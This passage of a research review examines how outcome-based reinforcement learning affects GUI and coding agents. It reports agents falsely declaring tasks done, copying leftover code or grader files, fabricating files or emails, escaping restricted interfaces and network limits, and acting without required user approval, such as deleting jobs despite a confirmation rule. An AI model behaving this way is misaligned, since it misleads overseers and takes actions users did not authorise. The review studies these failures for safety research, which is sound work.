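Counting an agent's checks shows whether it checks less often, but not whether it still needs to check. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, a study of coding agents, gives some evidence on both questions. Test runs fell by 45% during GRPO training in one setup, and by 44% to 57% in the study's other setups.

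The decline in testing continued in the agent's second pass through the training data, even though the researchers had given it a testing tool and automatic reminders to check its work. A separate model that was improving the agent's tools then changed the tool that prepares the final code for submission so that it ran the related tests automatically. The software warned the agent about any tests that failed.

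Two agents were trained from the same checkpoint, one with the old tools and one with tools that kept changing. The agent with changing tools solved 2.0 to 4.6 percentage points more problems on three benchmarks. If the agent had stopped testing only because its code no longer needed tests, automatic tests should not have helped. The improvement is only modest evidence against the efficiency view, because other changes to the tools may have contributed and each result comes from one training run.

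The same study also shows that the amount of shortening is a poor guide to the harm. The researchers gave some agents hints during training and removed them for the final test:

- Hints that named the code to change made training runs 40.8% shorter, measured in tokens, than ordinary GRPO. Without the hints, the agent then solved 32.7% of problems on average, compared with 35.3% for GRPO.
- Hints that explained only the general idea of the repair made runs 14.5% shorter, and the agent then solved 38.3%.

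The agents with specific hints could skip finding the faulty code, but later they had to find it themselves. An agent can therefore stop taking a useful step because its training tasks make that step unnecessary, even when the reward is accurate. Similarly, a GUI agent trained on a simulated website where every form submits correctly would have no reason to confirm that a submission went through.

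These results need to be repeated. Sahu and Pandey trained agents repeatedly with different data and random seeds, and the outcomes varied widely on the harder corrections. They estimate that, with this much variation, a single-run improvement of the size researchers usually publish would have the wrong sign about a third of the time.

### False claims by released agents

Studies of released models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but they show how often agents stop with the work undone. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered websites to make ordinary tasks harder. In one task, the agent had to return an item to Amazon, but the researchers intercepted the request and sent back a forged success message. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the message and declared the task finished at step 5. It could have opened the order's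 status page and discovered that the return had not gone through.

The agents in the study often declared completion wrongly:

| Agents | Runs that ended with the completion action | Share of those runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Four agents that read pages as text | 99–100% | 54–85% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (text) | about 65% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (text) | about 65% | 58% |
| Three agents that used only the graphical interface | 38–51% | 65–94% |

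The Claude models ended about 36% to 38% of all their runs with a false declaration of completion, compared with 54% or more for the other text-based agents. They made fewer false declarations because they declared completion less often. When they did declare it, they were wrong about as often as the best of the other agents. If reinforcement learning taught an agent to declare completion in more of its runs, its false declarations could increase without its judgment getting worse.

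On tasks that required an agent to go back and correct something, failed runs were longer than successful ones for five of the six text-based agents, by 2.4 steps on average. The researchers infer that the agents tried to recover and failed. A false claim can therefore come after a long effort and doesn't necessarily mean that the agent gave up.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examined skipped work more directly by asking agents to review sets of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file completely unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete reviews came with a report that either claimed the review was complete or didn't mention the gap. The files contained planted defects, and agents that overclaimed in this way missed them more often than agents that opened every file.

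Such results don't show why an agent makes a false claim. In *Done, But Not Sure*, agents sometimes reported success when they had made no progress. The paper suggests that the agent may have misjudged the situation, or that it may end episodes by reporting success by default, regardless of what happened. One would expect an outcome reward to produce such a default.

Comparing agents before and after training could test this. If outcome rewards teach agents to claim success by default, false claims should become more common even in runs where the agent has visibly achieved nothing. If agents only misjudge difficult screens, the increase should appear mainly in runs that look nearly complete. Developers who already label false claims during training, as SeekJudge does, could collect some of this evidence with little extra work.

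### Tasks that cannot be done

Impossible tasks are the best test of honest reporting because the only correct outcome is to report the problem. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) distinguishes instructions that contradict themselves, such as a request to click the delete button in order to save a file, from instructions that conflict with the screen, such as a request to click the red button when every button is blue. In both cases, the agent should terminate instead of substituting another action, such as clicking a blue button.

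Agents often stop before the work is done and checked. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) tests agents in situations that can lead them to act on things that aren't there, including some where the goal can't be achieved. Even when the information they had made the obstacle clear, agents invented interface elements, filled in the wrong fields, skipped the impossible step or reported success too early. They had better options in every scenario, such as reporting that the task was infeasible or messaging the user. The problem therefore existed in language model agents in general, so a high rate after reinforcement learning would not by itself show that the training caused it.

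The usual form of outcome-based training does little to correct the problem. Shi and colleagues filter out tasks that seem impossible, and the Qwen team keeps only tasks where some attempts succeed. So neither project's main training tasks would reward an agent for recognizing an impossible request.

Developers could include impossible tasks and give a reward of 1 for reporting them, but this creates a new incentive to give up. Suppose the agent thinks that a task is impossible with probability u, and that it would succeed with probability s if the task is possible. A report of impossibility earns u on average, and an attempt earns (1 − u)s. The report pays better if

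u > s / (1 + s)

An agent with s = 80% should report a task as impossible only if it is at least 44% sure. With s = 30%, the threshold is 23%. A weak agent would therefore gain by calling a hard task impossible even when the task is probably feasible.

A penalty of c for wrongly calling a feasible task impossible raises the threshold to

u > (s + c) / (1 + s + c)

With s = 30% and c = 0.5, the agent again has to be at least 44% sure. Shi and colleagues' penalty for early failure could serve this purpose if developers applied it only to feasible tasks. The penalty shrinks as the run goes on, so it would also encourage the agent to look around before deciding that a task can't be done. Developers would need to know which training tasks are impossible, and a filter that relies on the agent's claims of success can't identify those tasks.

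## Whether agents learn shortcuts that satisfy the checker

An agent that stops early or falsely claims success earns reward only if the checker misses the failure. An agent could also learn to produce exactly what the checker tests without doing what the user asked. GUI researchers have documented this most clearly in training that only teaches a model to locate items on a screen. For longer tasks, most of the evidence comes from released models and from agents that write code or use a command line.

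### Faster routes and shortcuts

Suppose a user has a spreadsheet of 200 orders and asks for a new column with each order's total. The totals should update when a price changes. The checker opens the saved file and compares the 200 totals with those in a reference file. An agent could pass this check in at least six ways.

| How the agent fills the column | Does the user get what they asked for? |
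|---|---|
| Types a formula into each of the 200 cells | Yes |
| Types one formula and copies it down with a keyboard shortcut | Yes |
| Runs a script that inserts the formulas, where the user allows scripts | Yes |
| Runs the same script after the user has ruled out scripts | The right file, by a forbidden method |
| Works out the totals elsewhere and pastes them in as fixed numbers | No, because the totals won't update |
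| Finds the reference file and copies its totals | No, for the same reason |

A method is legitimate if the result meets the whole request, including the parts that the checker ignores, and the agent uses only the means it is allowed to use. The keyboard shortcut and the permitted script are therefore legitimate however much time they save. Pasting fixed numbers is an environment shortcut even if it takes longer than copying a formula down.

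A stricter checker could require formulas in the cells, which would catch both the pasted numbers and the copied ones. It would still pass a run that used the forbidden script, because the saved file is identical to one made by permitted means.

An agent can learn a shortcut without intending to cheat. For example, it might paste fixed numbers because it misread the request, and training would still reinforce the pasting. Observers can therefore count shortcuts from agents' behavior without first determining what the agents understood.

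### Box size in single-step training

Before an agent can click a button, it has to find the button on the screen, a skill called grounding. *GUI-G1* (Zhou, Dai et al., 2025) studied how different rewards affect this skill by training Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on 900 examples from phones, websites and desktop programs. In each example, the model received a screenshot and a description of an item, and answered with the coordinates of a box around that item.

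One study compared two common rewards. The hit reward is 1 if the center of the predicted box lies inside the true box, and 0 otherwise. The overlap reward is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Each reward improved the quantity it measured and eventually worsened the other.

| Reward | Size of predicted boxes | Centers inside the target | Overlap with the true box |
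|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Shrank | Rose | Fell later in training |
| Overlap | Grew | Fell | Rose |

Zhou and colleagues trace this to the way GRPO compares several answers to the same question. A simple example shows how box size comes into it. Suppose the button is 100 pixels wide, and the model proposes two boxes of the correct height:

- Box A is 40 pixels wide and centered on the button. Its overlap score is 40/100 = 0.40.
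- Box B is 220 pixels wide, with its center 60 pixels to the right of the button's center. It covers the whole button, so its overlap score is 100/220 ≈ 0.45. But its center is 10 pixels outside the button, so a click there would miss.

If these two answers form a group, the overlap reward gives box A an advantage of −1 and box B an advantage of +1. The hit reward reverses these advantages. Over many such groups, the overlap reward favors large boxes that are sure to cover the target, and the hit reward favors small boxes near its middle.

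Zhou and colleagues call both results reward hacking, but the small boxes learned under the hit reward do no harm to a user if the agent clicks at the center of its box, and those clicks became more accurate. The overlap reward led to a worse result for users because clicks became less accurate while the reward rose.

Adding the two rewards together didn't fully solve the problem, because one of them could still dominate training. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a third reward for placing the edges of the box correctly. If e₁ to e₄ are the errors of the four edges, as fractions of the screen's width or height, then

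R_box = 4 / (1/(1 − e₁) + 1/(1 − e₂) + 1/(1 − e₃) + 1/(1 − e₄))

The full reward in their final model was

R = R_hit + 0.25 R_IoU + 0.125 R_box

Adding the third reward improved accuracy and overlap, and brought the predicted boxes closer to the true size. When the third reward was used alone, the model did not learn to answer in the required format. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this reward scores bad answers too generously. Under its formula, a box with every edge off by a tenth of the screen still earns 0.9, although it may miss a small button entirely.

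Zhou and colleagues varied the reward and followed the same model through training, which is strong evidence that the reward caused the change. But each attempt was a single answer to a single screenshot. The model had no task to complete or software to manipulate, so it could not skip work or tamper with anything. It only adjusted a quantity that the reward left free. The experiment shows that GUI models can drift quickly toward whatever a reward measures, but not whether they find shortcuts through longer tasks.

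### Tasks that cannot be done as specified

Anthropic has tested whether its models take shortcuts in longer GUI work by giving them computer tasks that can't be done as specified. Apparent success on such a task is a sign that the agent has substituted something else, whereas an ordinary task can be completed honestly, so an observer has to work out how the agent succeeded. For example, an agent asked for figures from a file that doesn't exist might invent the file.

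*Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports the share of attempts that counted as hacks. Anthropic tested the models with a neutral prompt and with one that discouraged hacking. It also ran a similar test with impossible coding problems.

| Test | Prompt | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible GUI tasks | Neutral | 13.3% | 24.0% |
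| Impossible GUI tasks | Discourages hacking | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Impossible coding problems | Neutral | 37.5% | 45.0% |
| Impossible coding problems | Discourages hacking | 20.0% | 37.5% |

The instruction cut Mythos Preview's rate on GUI tasks by about 70%. Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0% to 31.6% with the instruction, which could be a real effect or chance, because the summary doesn't give the number of attempts. With 50 attempts per prompt, the rise would be about four extra hacks, well within chance, but with 500 it would be hard to attribute to chance. The summary also doesn't define what counted as a hack on the GUI tasks, so the rates could include anything from a reasonable workaround that the agent failed to disclose to fabrication.

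The comparison is between released models, so it can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either. The later model hacked less often on both tests and responded more to the instruction, which shows that the tendency is not fixed. If outcome rewards push agents toward shortcuts, other parts of training can evidently counteract some of that push.

The rates are also weak evidence of how often the models take shortcuts in ordinary work. An impossible task can't be completed legitimately, so even an agent that always prefers to do the work properly has to either use a hack or admit failure.

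Anthropic's review of training runs bears more directly on what agents learn. According to *Reward Hacking*, the company used automated summaries to review several hundred thousand runs. In about 0.2% of them, Mythos Preview obtained more access than the task allowed after being blocked. In some of these, it got from a restricted graphical interface to a command line. In about 0.05% of the runs, it tried to get around network restrictions, and about a fifth of those attempts succeeded. Some of the successful attempts let the model download data that shortened the task. Prompts asking the model not to gain extra access did not always work.

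Even at 0.2%, a project with 250,000 training runs would contain about 500 such runs. If the checker rewards them, the agent would have enough examples to learn from, unlike with the "done" action, which Sahu and Pandey's agent almost never tried. The summary doesn't report how many of these runs earned reward or whether they became more common during training.

Anthropic compared Mythos Preview's base model with the model after post-training, the later stages of training, which include reinforcement learning. "Task cheating" increased more than any other category of misaligned behavior, by 0.35 on a scale that the summary of the results doesn't define. Anthropic traced at least some of the effects of post-training to particular training data that reinforced related behavior. This is one of the few before-and-after results on shortcuts for any agent, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement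 learning from that of other post-training methods, or separate GUI work from coding.

### Comparison with coding and terminal agents

Researchers have studied shortcuts in more detail in agents that write code or type commands in a terminal than in GUI agents. Coding and terminal agents can read many files directly, so their results show what outcome rewards can lead agents to do when a shortcut is easy to take. These results don't show how often to expect shortcuts from GUI agents.

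In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mixture of coding, terminal and office tasks. In one set of tasks, the agent had to add a feature to an existing program. Some environments still contained a finished version of the missing code, which the agents found and copied. In one early training run, agents copied the code in 12.33% of all attempts at these tasks and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned reward. Based on these figures, an attempt with copying was about 5.3 times as likely to earn reward as one without.

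The difficulty of the tasks probably encouraged copying. When Zhang and colleagues screened the tasks, a model failed all eight attempts at about 83% of them. Suppose that on such a task, seven of eight runs try honestly and fail, and one copies the answer and passes. The method used in *Maco-RL* subtracts the average reward of the other runs from each run's own reward, so the copying run has an advantage of +1 and each honest run has −0.14. Training on this group therefore reinforces only the copying run.

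Zhang and colleagues' figures show that the reward strongly favored copying. They don't show whether training made copying more common, because the paper doesn't report how often the model copied before training. The team then removed the leftover code and protected the test files from changes.

A second problem in the same project shows how fast a behavior can spread when a judge penalizes it too little. A language model did part of the grading for the office tasks, and it was too lenient toward commands that the software could not read. At training step 93, one run received full reward although the software had rejected 90 malformed commands over 144 turns. By step 95, all 256 office runs used for training contained such rejections, which affected 94.3% of turns. These errors were not a shortcut, because the agent gained nothing from them. Neither a small penalty for each error nor a lower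 limit on turns prevented another collapse. Training remained stable only after the team began ending each run with zero reward at its first malformed command.

Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TMAX*, looked for shortcuts after training a terminal agent with an outcome reward. They describe their search as a light check, and it turned up two clear cases on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0:

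- The agent had to work out a secret key by analyzing a cipher. It read the key from the program's internal data instead, called this cheating in its reasoning, and submitted the answer anyway.
- The agent accidentally deleted the documents that it was supposed to process. It replaced them with placeholder files and wrote the expected results by hand.

Both runs scored zero, so neither shortcut satisfied the benchmark's checkers. The two cases show that a trained agent may attempt a shortcut even when it acknowledges in its reasoning that it hasn't done the task properly. Ivison and colleagues don't report a similar check of the model before training, so the cases don't show where this tendency came from.

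The project's training data is more informative. A language model generated the tasks and their checkers. Another model, GPT 5.6 Sol, reviewed all 14,601 tasks and judged that 76.4% had checkers too weak to enforce a correct solution. In a further 10.9%, the agent could find the answer or the tests. GPT 5.6 Sol repaired most of these tasks, and Ivison and colleagues dropped the rest.

Ivison and colleagues then compared agents trained on the original and the repaired tasks. On a lighter version of Terminal-Bench, success was 49.4% before training, 59.8% after training on the original tasks and 65.6% after training on the repaired ones. On the full benchmark (version 2.1), it was 20.5%, 27.3% and 29.6%. They think the repairs helped because the agent could rely less on shortcuts. This is plausible, but they didn't count shortcuts in either training run, and the difference between the two trained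 agents on the full benchmark is within the margin of error. Training on the original tasks alone produced most of the improvement, so an agent can learn a lot of real skill from checkers that it could often have satisfied without finishing the work.

### The closest test of reinforcement learning

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures shortcuts in agents that work with files and commands. Every task has an honest solution as well as opportunities to cheat. In one task, the agent has to extract certain records from a large log, which takes about eight commands. In one run, OpenAI's o3 instead found a file intended for the grader and copied the answers from it with two commands. The benchmark scores correctness and cheating separately, so it recorded this run as both correct and an exploit.

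Across 13 released models, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman highlights R1-Zero because it shares its architecture and initial training with DeepSeek-V3, whose exploit rate was 0.6%. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, whereas V3's later training focused on supervised fine-tuning.

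This is closer to a controlled experiment than most comparisons of released models, but it doesn't compare one model before and after reinforcement learning. The two models started from the same point and were trained differently. V3's fine-tuning may have taught it to avoid shortcuts, in which case some of the gap comes from R1-Zero lacking that fine-tuning rather than from reinforcement learning. Thaman therefore describes the result as an association. The 0% rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably lead to a high rate, since developers typically use it for models of this kind.

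Low rates may not hold on harder tasks, since models that almost never exploited the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that the later stages of training suppress shortcuts only while an honest solution remains manageable. The rates on Anthropic's impossible tasks fit this pattern, because those tasks have no honest solution.

Simple changes to the environment, such as removing the agent's access to the grader's files, lowered the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, from about 6.5% to 0.8% (a relative drop of 87.7%). The agents solved as many tasks as before. Because the models had not changed, this supports the view that faulty checkers and leaky environments are a major cause of exploits.

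### Harder to exploit, or less often examined

Published accounts of GUI training describe few environment shortcuts, possibly because a graphical interface gives agents fewer chances to take them. The coding agents copied leftover code or read the grader's files, and an agent confined to one program's windows can't easily do either. In Anthropic's tests, both models hacked less often on GUI tasks than on coding problems, whichever prompt they received. But the interface may not be the reason, since the hacks available in the two sets of tasks may not be equally tempting.

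The protection also depends on what the agent can reach through the screen. A desktop often includes a file manager and sometimes a terminal, and some agents that use screenshots can also run commands directly. Hiding the command line is not always enough, since Mythos Preview escaped from restricted interfaces during training.

GUI agents may also have less need for hidden files, because their checkers can be easier to satisfy. When a model judges a run from screenshots, an agent only has to make the screen look right. In the spreadsheet task, a judge that sees the finished column can't distinguish formulas from pasted numbers unless the agent selects one of its cells. Some of the runs that passed CUAJudge but failed the scripts in Wan and colleagues' experiment may have been such shortcuts. Shortcuts in GUI work may therefore look more like unfinished work than tampering, which makes them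 easier to overlook.

Few teams have looked closely for shortcuts that satisfy the checker. The UI-TARS-2 team inspected rewards by hand and found no substantial signs of reward hacking, while Wang and colleagues screened out defective scripts before training. If a team examines 100 runs and finds no shortcut, the true rate could be as high as 3%. At the 0.2% rate of unauthorized access in Anthropic's training runs, a team would have to examine about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Reviewing GUI runs is also slower than reviewing coding runs, because a reader can search a coding agent's commands as text but has to reconstruct a GUI agent's actions from clicks and screenshots.

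Good behavior in text doesn't always carry over to graphical interfaces. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* reports that Anthropic's tests of the model in graphical interfaces found kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer when it worked only with text. Anthropic concluded that its standard alignment training was probably less effective in these interfaces. The finding concerns harmful requests from users, not shortcuts, but it gives some reason to doubt that GUI agents behave better than other agents.

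The lack of close inspection is therefore the better-supported explanation for the small number of reports. Zhou and colleagues and Anthropic both found exploitation when they measured it directly. Graphical interfaces probably prevent some kinds of tampering, but no published comparison shows that GUI agents learn fewer shortcuts from outcome rewards than coding agents do.

Researchers could adapt Thaman's method to settle the question. They could prepare two versions of spreadsheet tasks, one with the reference file where the agent can open it and one without, and give both to the same agent before and after reinforcement learning, through the graphical interface and through a terminal. If training teaches agents to seek out shortcuts, the share of runs that open the reference file should be higher after training. If the graphical interface protects against this, the increase should be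 smaller there than in the terminal.

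## Whether agents learn to stop asking the user for confirmation

The spreadsheet agent could fill in its column honestly and correctly, then email the file to a client before the user had read it. The usual safeguard is for the agent to ask the user for confirmation before it buys something, sends a message, deletes data or changes permissions. If nobody in the training environment answers, a run that stops to ask gets no reward, and training makes asking less likely. Developers can also train agents to ask, so the dispute is about whether outcome-based training makes agents less likely to ask and whether separate training can prevent this.

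No developer appears to have published confirmation rates for the same GUI agent before and after outcome-based training. The available figures are for finished products from OpenAI and Anthropic, and for one research project that trained an agent to ask.

### How often OpenAI's agents ask

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes an agent that used websites through screenshots, clicks and typing. Supervised learning taught it to read screens and click accurately, and reinforcement learning improved its reasoning and error correction.

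OpenAI first tested a version without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled users' likely requests. That version made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. Users could have undone eight within minutes, but the other five were partly irreversible or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

OpenAI aimed to have Operator ask before finalizing any action that affects the outside world. In one example, a user told it to delete all emails under a certain label. Operator selected them, said it was about to delete them, and asked whether to proceed. On 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action, its average confirmation recall was 92%.

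OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. The reduction depends on how often the agent asks before making a mistake and how often users then notice it. If the agent asks before 92% of its mistaken actions, users would have to notice about 98% of the mistakes they are asked about to prevent 90% of all mistakes. If they noticed only half, confirmations would prevent 46%.

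In May 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model behind Operator with one based on its reasoning model o3. The new version scored 94% on the same test, according to an addendum to the system card for o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025). The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), published two months later, compares both versions of Operator with a successor that could also use a terminal and connect to services such as Google Drive.

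| Date of the figures | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 92% | not yet released | not yet released |
| May 2025 | 92% | 94% | not yet released |
| July 2025 | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |

Both Operators scored one to two points lower in July than in May, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. Chance or a change in the test or its grading could have lowered both scores. Two points are about 12 of the 607 tasks if every task counts equally, so chance could also explain the difference between the two Operators in May.

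OpenAI says that the July figure for ChatGPT agent is too low because a large fraction of the recorded failures were errors in the evaluation. If half of the failures were such errors, the true recall would be 95.5%. It is therefore safest to compare the July figures with each other. Among these, ChatGPT agent falls between the two Operators, and all three are within 1.3 points of each other.

ChatGPT agent did better on the most serious actions, asking before 100.0% of financial transactions and permission changes and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. Its misses were therefore mostly on less serious actions, but the chance of at least one miss grows over a long task. With a recall of 91% and five independent actions that need consent, the agent would ask before all five only 62% of the time.

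### What the confirmation figures leave out

OpenAI trained agents explicitly to ask for confirmation, rather than leaving this to the outcome reward. It fine-tuned the o3 version of Operator on additional safety data, including datasets for teaching it when to confirm and when to refuse. It also trained ChatGPT agent to ask before actions such as making purchases and sending emails.

The published recall therefore reflects the combined effect of all this training. It shows that an agent can go through reinforcement learning and still ask before most risky actions, but it can't show whether outcome-based training preserved this habit, or weakened it and the confirmation data then restored it.

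OpenAI published a more informative comparison for prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in content such as web pages. In difficult scenarios, the first Operator was susceptible to 62% of the attacks with no safeguards, 47% with protective prompting alone and 23% in its final form. The same comparison for confirmations would show how much of the 92% recall came from the safeguards. OpenAI would also have to test the model just before and just after outcome-based reinforcement learning to isolate the effect of the outcome reward.

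### Acting without approval in Anthropic's models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a change for the worse. Anthropic modified the software in a set of GUI tasks so that the intended solution was impossible. It then counted how often the model worked around the obstacle without asking for approval, which it calls over-eagerness. Opus 4.6 did this more often than earlier Claude models:

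- When it had to forward an email that wasn't in the inbox, it sometimes wrote the email itself from invented information and sent it.
- When it had to tag an issue in a code repository that didn't exist, it created the repository and an issue to tag.
- When a website's interface was broken, it often ran JavaScript or used exposed programming interfaces, despite instructions to use only the graphical interface.

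Unlike earlier models, Opus 4.6 continued to do this when the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, discouraged it.

Opus 4.6 was, however, slightly less likely than Opus 4.5 to commit blatant violations, such as using someone's credentials to get past a login page. So its training may have taught it to avoid these violations without teaching it that an invented email also needs the user's approval.

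These results don't contradict OpenAI's, because the tests cover different situations. OpenAI tested actions that its policy had already identified as risky, such as completing a purchase. In Anthropic's tests, the task had broken down and the agent had to recognize that its improvised solution went beyond what the user had approved. An agent could reliably ask for confirmation before a purchase and still work around a missing file in a way the user hadn't approved.

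Later Claude models did better on several related measures. For example, the rate of destructive actions on live production systems was 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Claude Opus 4.6*, an online summary comparing the two models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 adds a measure called approval-gate bypass, which covers actions the model takes without the required human approval. Anthropic used two investigator models to run about 3,200 test sessions on each model it compared, some on an isolated Linux desktop. Opus 5 scored at least as well as Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5. Reckless tool use, meaning consequential, hard-to-reverse actions that go beyond the request, also fell significantly.

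Opus 5 ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8. In one session, it had been reminded that any deletion required the user's confirmation in the current turn. Opus 5 quoted the reminder in its private reasoning, but decided that an earlier instruction to "clean up the batch" was enough and deleted 120 jobs.

All these results compare released models, so they don't show that outcome-based training caused either the rise in over-eagerness or the later improvement.

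### Lost in training or never learned for screens

Two rival explanations might account for a GUI agent acting without asking the user. One is that outcome-based training removes the habit of asking, as the earlier calculation predicts for runs in which a pause earns no reward. The other is that the agent never learned the habit for graphical interfaces. If developers teach caution mainly through text conversations, an agent may discuss a risky email sensibly in a chat but click Send without asking.

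Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, that standard alignment training is probably less effective in graphical interfaces, provides some support for the second explanation. But Anthropic based it on a small pilot test of misuse, in which the model helped with bookkeeping for what was strongly implied to be a criminal gang. Applying the conclusion to confirmations is therefore a further inference.

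The coding results for Opus 4.6 also fit this explanation. Across more than 100 realistic coding scenarios, Opus 4.6 was more careful than Opus 4.5 to avoid destructive actions and more likely to warn users about data loss. But it was more over-eager than Opus 4.5 on the GUI tasks, so its greater caution in coding evidently didn't extend to them. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic had made the GUI tasks impossible, while the coding scenarios included many ordinary jobs.

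Three other findings suggest that poor transfer from text to screens is not the whole explanation:

- Opus 4.5 had similar weaknesses in the GUI misuse tests. If the gap between text and screens was about the same for both models, it can't by itself explain why Opus 4.6 was more over-eager.
- Opus 4.6 also overstepped in text-based work. When Anthropic employees used it internally, it once needed to log in to GitHub, a service for sharing code. Instead of asking the user to log in, it found and used an access token that it knew belonged to someone else.
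- Opus 4.6 disregarded prompts against over-eager behavior, and Opus 5 quoted a confirmation rule before breaking it. An agent that simply failed to recognize a situation requiring consent would be unlikely to reason about the rule first.

These findings suggest that a strong tendency to finish the task can override caution in any interface. Outcome rewards could create such a tendency, but the evidence that they did here is indirect. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand of Opus 4.6's training transcripts and found that over-eagerness was among the most common concerning behaviors in its reinforcement learning runs. A review of about 1.5 million training runs for Opus 5 also found that the model sometimes took irreversible or forbidden actions without first checking with the user.

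A behavior can appear during training without being reinforced. In one of Opus 5's training runs, a user asked only for an explanation of some code. The model found a bug, considered asking whether to fix it, and then fixed it without asking. Anthropic notes that this run was not rewarded. To determine whether reinforcement learning encouraged such behavior, Anthropic would have to compare the rewards for asking and not asking across many runs.

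*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the Opus 4.6 assessment, objects that Anthropic lists these behaviors without investigating what in training produces them. The objection is fair and applies to both explanations. Counting confirmations on matching tasks in text and in a graphical interface, before and after reinforcement learning, would help distinguish the two. If the habit of asking never carried over from text to graphical interfaces, the rate there should be low before reinforcement learning. If outcome-based training weakens the habit, the rate should start higher and fall.

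The two causes could also combine. If an agent rarely asks for confirmation when using a GUI, outcome-based training has little asking to reduce, but a better reward would also have few successful examples of asking to reinforce. Developers would probably first have to use demonstrations to teach the agent to ask.

### Training an agent to ask

Wu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *VeriOS*, trained GUI agents in this way. They collected 622 screenshots from phones, tablets, computers and websites. About 60% showed situations in which the agent should consult the user, of four kinds:

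- sensitive actions, such as tapping a control that might give away the user's location;
- missing information in the user's request;
- several reasonable choices, with no indication of which one the user prefers;
- problems with the device, such as a lost connection or an unexpected pop-up.

The remaining screenshots showed normal situations in which the agent should act without consulting the user. Annotators labeled each screenshot with the kind of situation and the correct action. Where the agent should consult the user, the annotators also wrote the agent's question and the user's answer.

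Wu and colleagues turned each screenshot into two training examples. In the first, the model received the instruction and the screenshot, and had to name the situation and write a question if one was needed. In the second, it also received the question and the answer, and had to choose the action. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL by alternating between the two kinds of example, to train asking and acting together.

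They then trained the model further with GRPO. The reward was

R = (r_scene + r_action) / 2

where r_scene is 1 if the model names the situation and words the question correctly, and 0 otherwise. The action reward r_action gives half a point for the right type of action and half for the right details, such as where to tap. If the model taps the correct button but fails to identify a sensitive situation, it earns only 0.5. If it also asks the right question, it earns 1. Under an ordinary outcome reward, both responses could earn the same.

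The table shows the percentage of test screens on which each model took the correct action.

| Model | Sensitive actions | Missing information | Normal screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 44.4 | 0.0 | 37.8 |
| 7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 81.5 | 71.4 | 47.6 |
| 7B, after GRPO | 81.5 | 71.4 | 48.2 |
| 32B, untrained | 77.8 | 14.3 | 61.0 |
| 32B, after supervised fine-tuning | 93.0 | 71.4 | 69.5 |
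| 32B, after GRPO | 94.1 | 73.2 | 70.1 |

Almost all of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning. The overall scores that Wu and colleagues report rise during GRPO by 8.2 points for the smaller model and 4.9 for the larger one. But the scores before GRPO count every screen equally, while those after it match a simple average of the scores for the five kinds of screen. Using that simple average at both stages reduces the gains to 0.8 and 1.6 points.

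Still, the same models performed no worse on sensitive screens after reinforcement learning than before it. This suggests that reinforcement learning need not make agents less cautious when the reward includes asking for confirmation. Wu and colleagues didn't train a version without that reward, so the experiment can't show what an ordinary outcome reward would have done.

The scores also measure how often the agents acted correctly, not how often they asked for confirmation when they should have. GPT-4o, which wasn't trained with this method, got 81.5% on the sensitive screens, the same as the trained 7B model. The percentages imply that only 27 of the 187 test screens involved sensitive actions, so each was worth 3.7 points. Because the agents responded to one screen at a time, the test doesn't show whether they would keep asking through a long task.

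Another comparison by Wu and colleagues is more relevant to how agents might lose the habit of asking for confirmation. When they alternated the two kinds of training example, the 7B model identified the situation correctly on 80.2% of screens. When they trained it on one kind for several passes and then on the other, its accuracy was 47.1%. The 32B model's accuracy was 74.9% with alternating training and 59.4% with sequential training. They attribute the difference to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses one skill while it learns another.

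This was supervised learning, so a reward can't have caused the loss of the behavior. A GUI agent could therefore ask less after reinforcement learning because its training no longer included examples of asking, even if the reward didn't penalize questions. Mixing such examples into the later stage could help in either case.

### Rewards that make asking worthwhile

Many development projects train in separate stages. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a phone agent with two ways to involve the user. The agent uses "clarify" to ask for information missing from the instruction, and "call_user" to stop at a critical screen, such as a payment or deletion, and hand control back to the user. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the agent when to use each action, and reinforcement learning then rewards it based on the state its actions produce.

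An agent may know exactly how to do something and still need the user's permission. Some earlier systems asked for help when the agent's confidence fell below a threshold. This can catch cases where the agent is confused, but an agent that is certain which button completes a purchase would click it without asking for consent.

Whether a reward based on the final state discourages "call_user" depends on which state the developers set the checker to accept. If a run passes only when the payment has gone through, handing control to the user leads to failure. If the checker instead requires the right items in the basket, an open payment screen and no payment made, the agent has to stop at that point to earn the reward.

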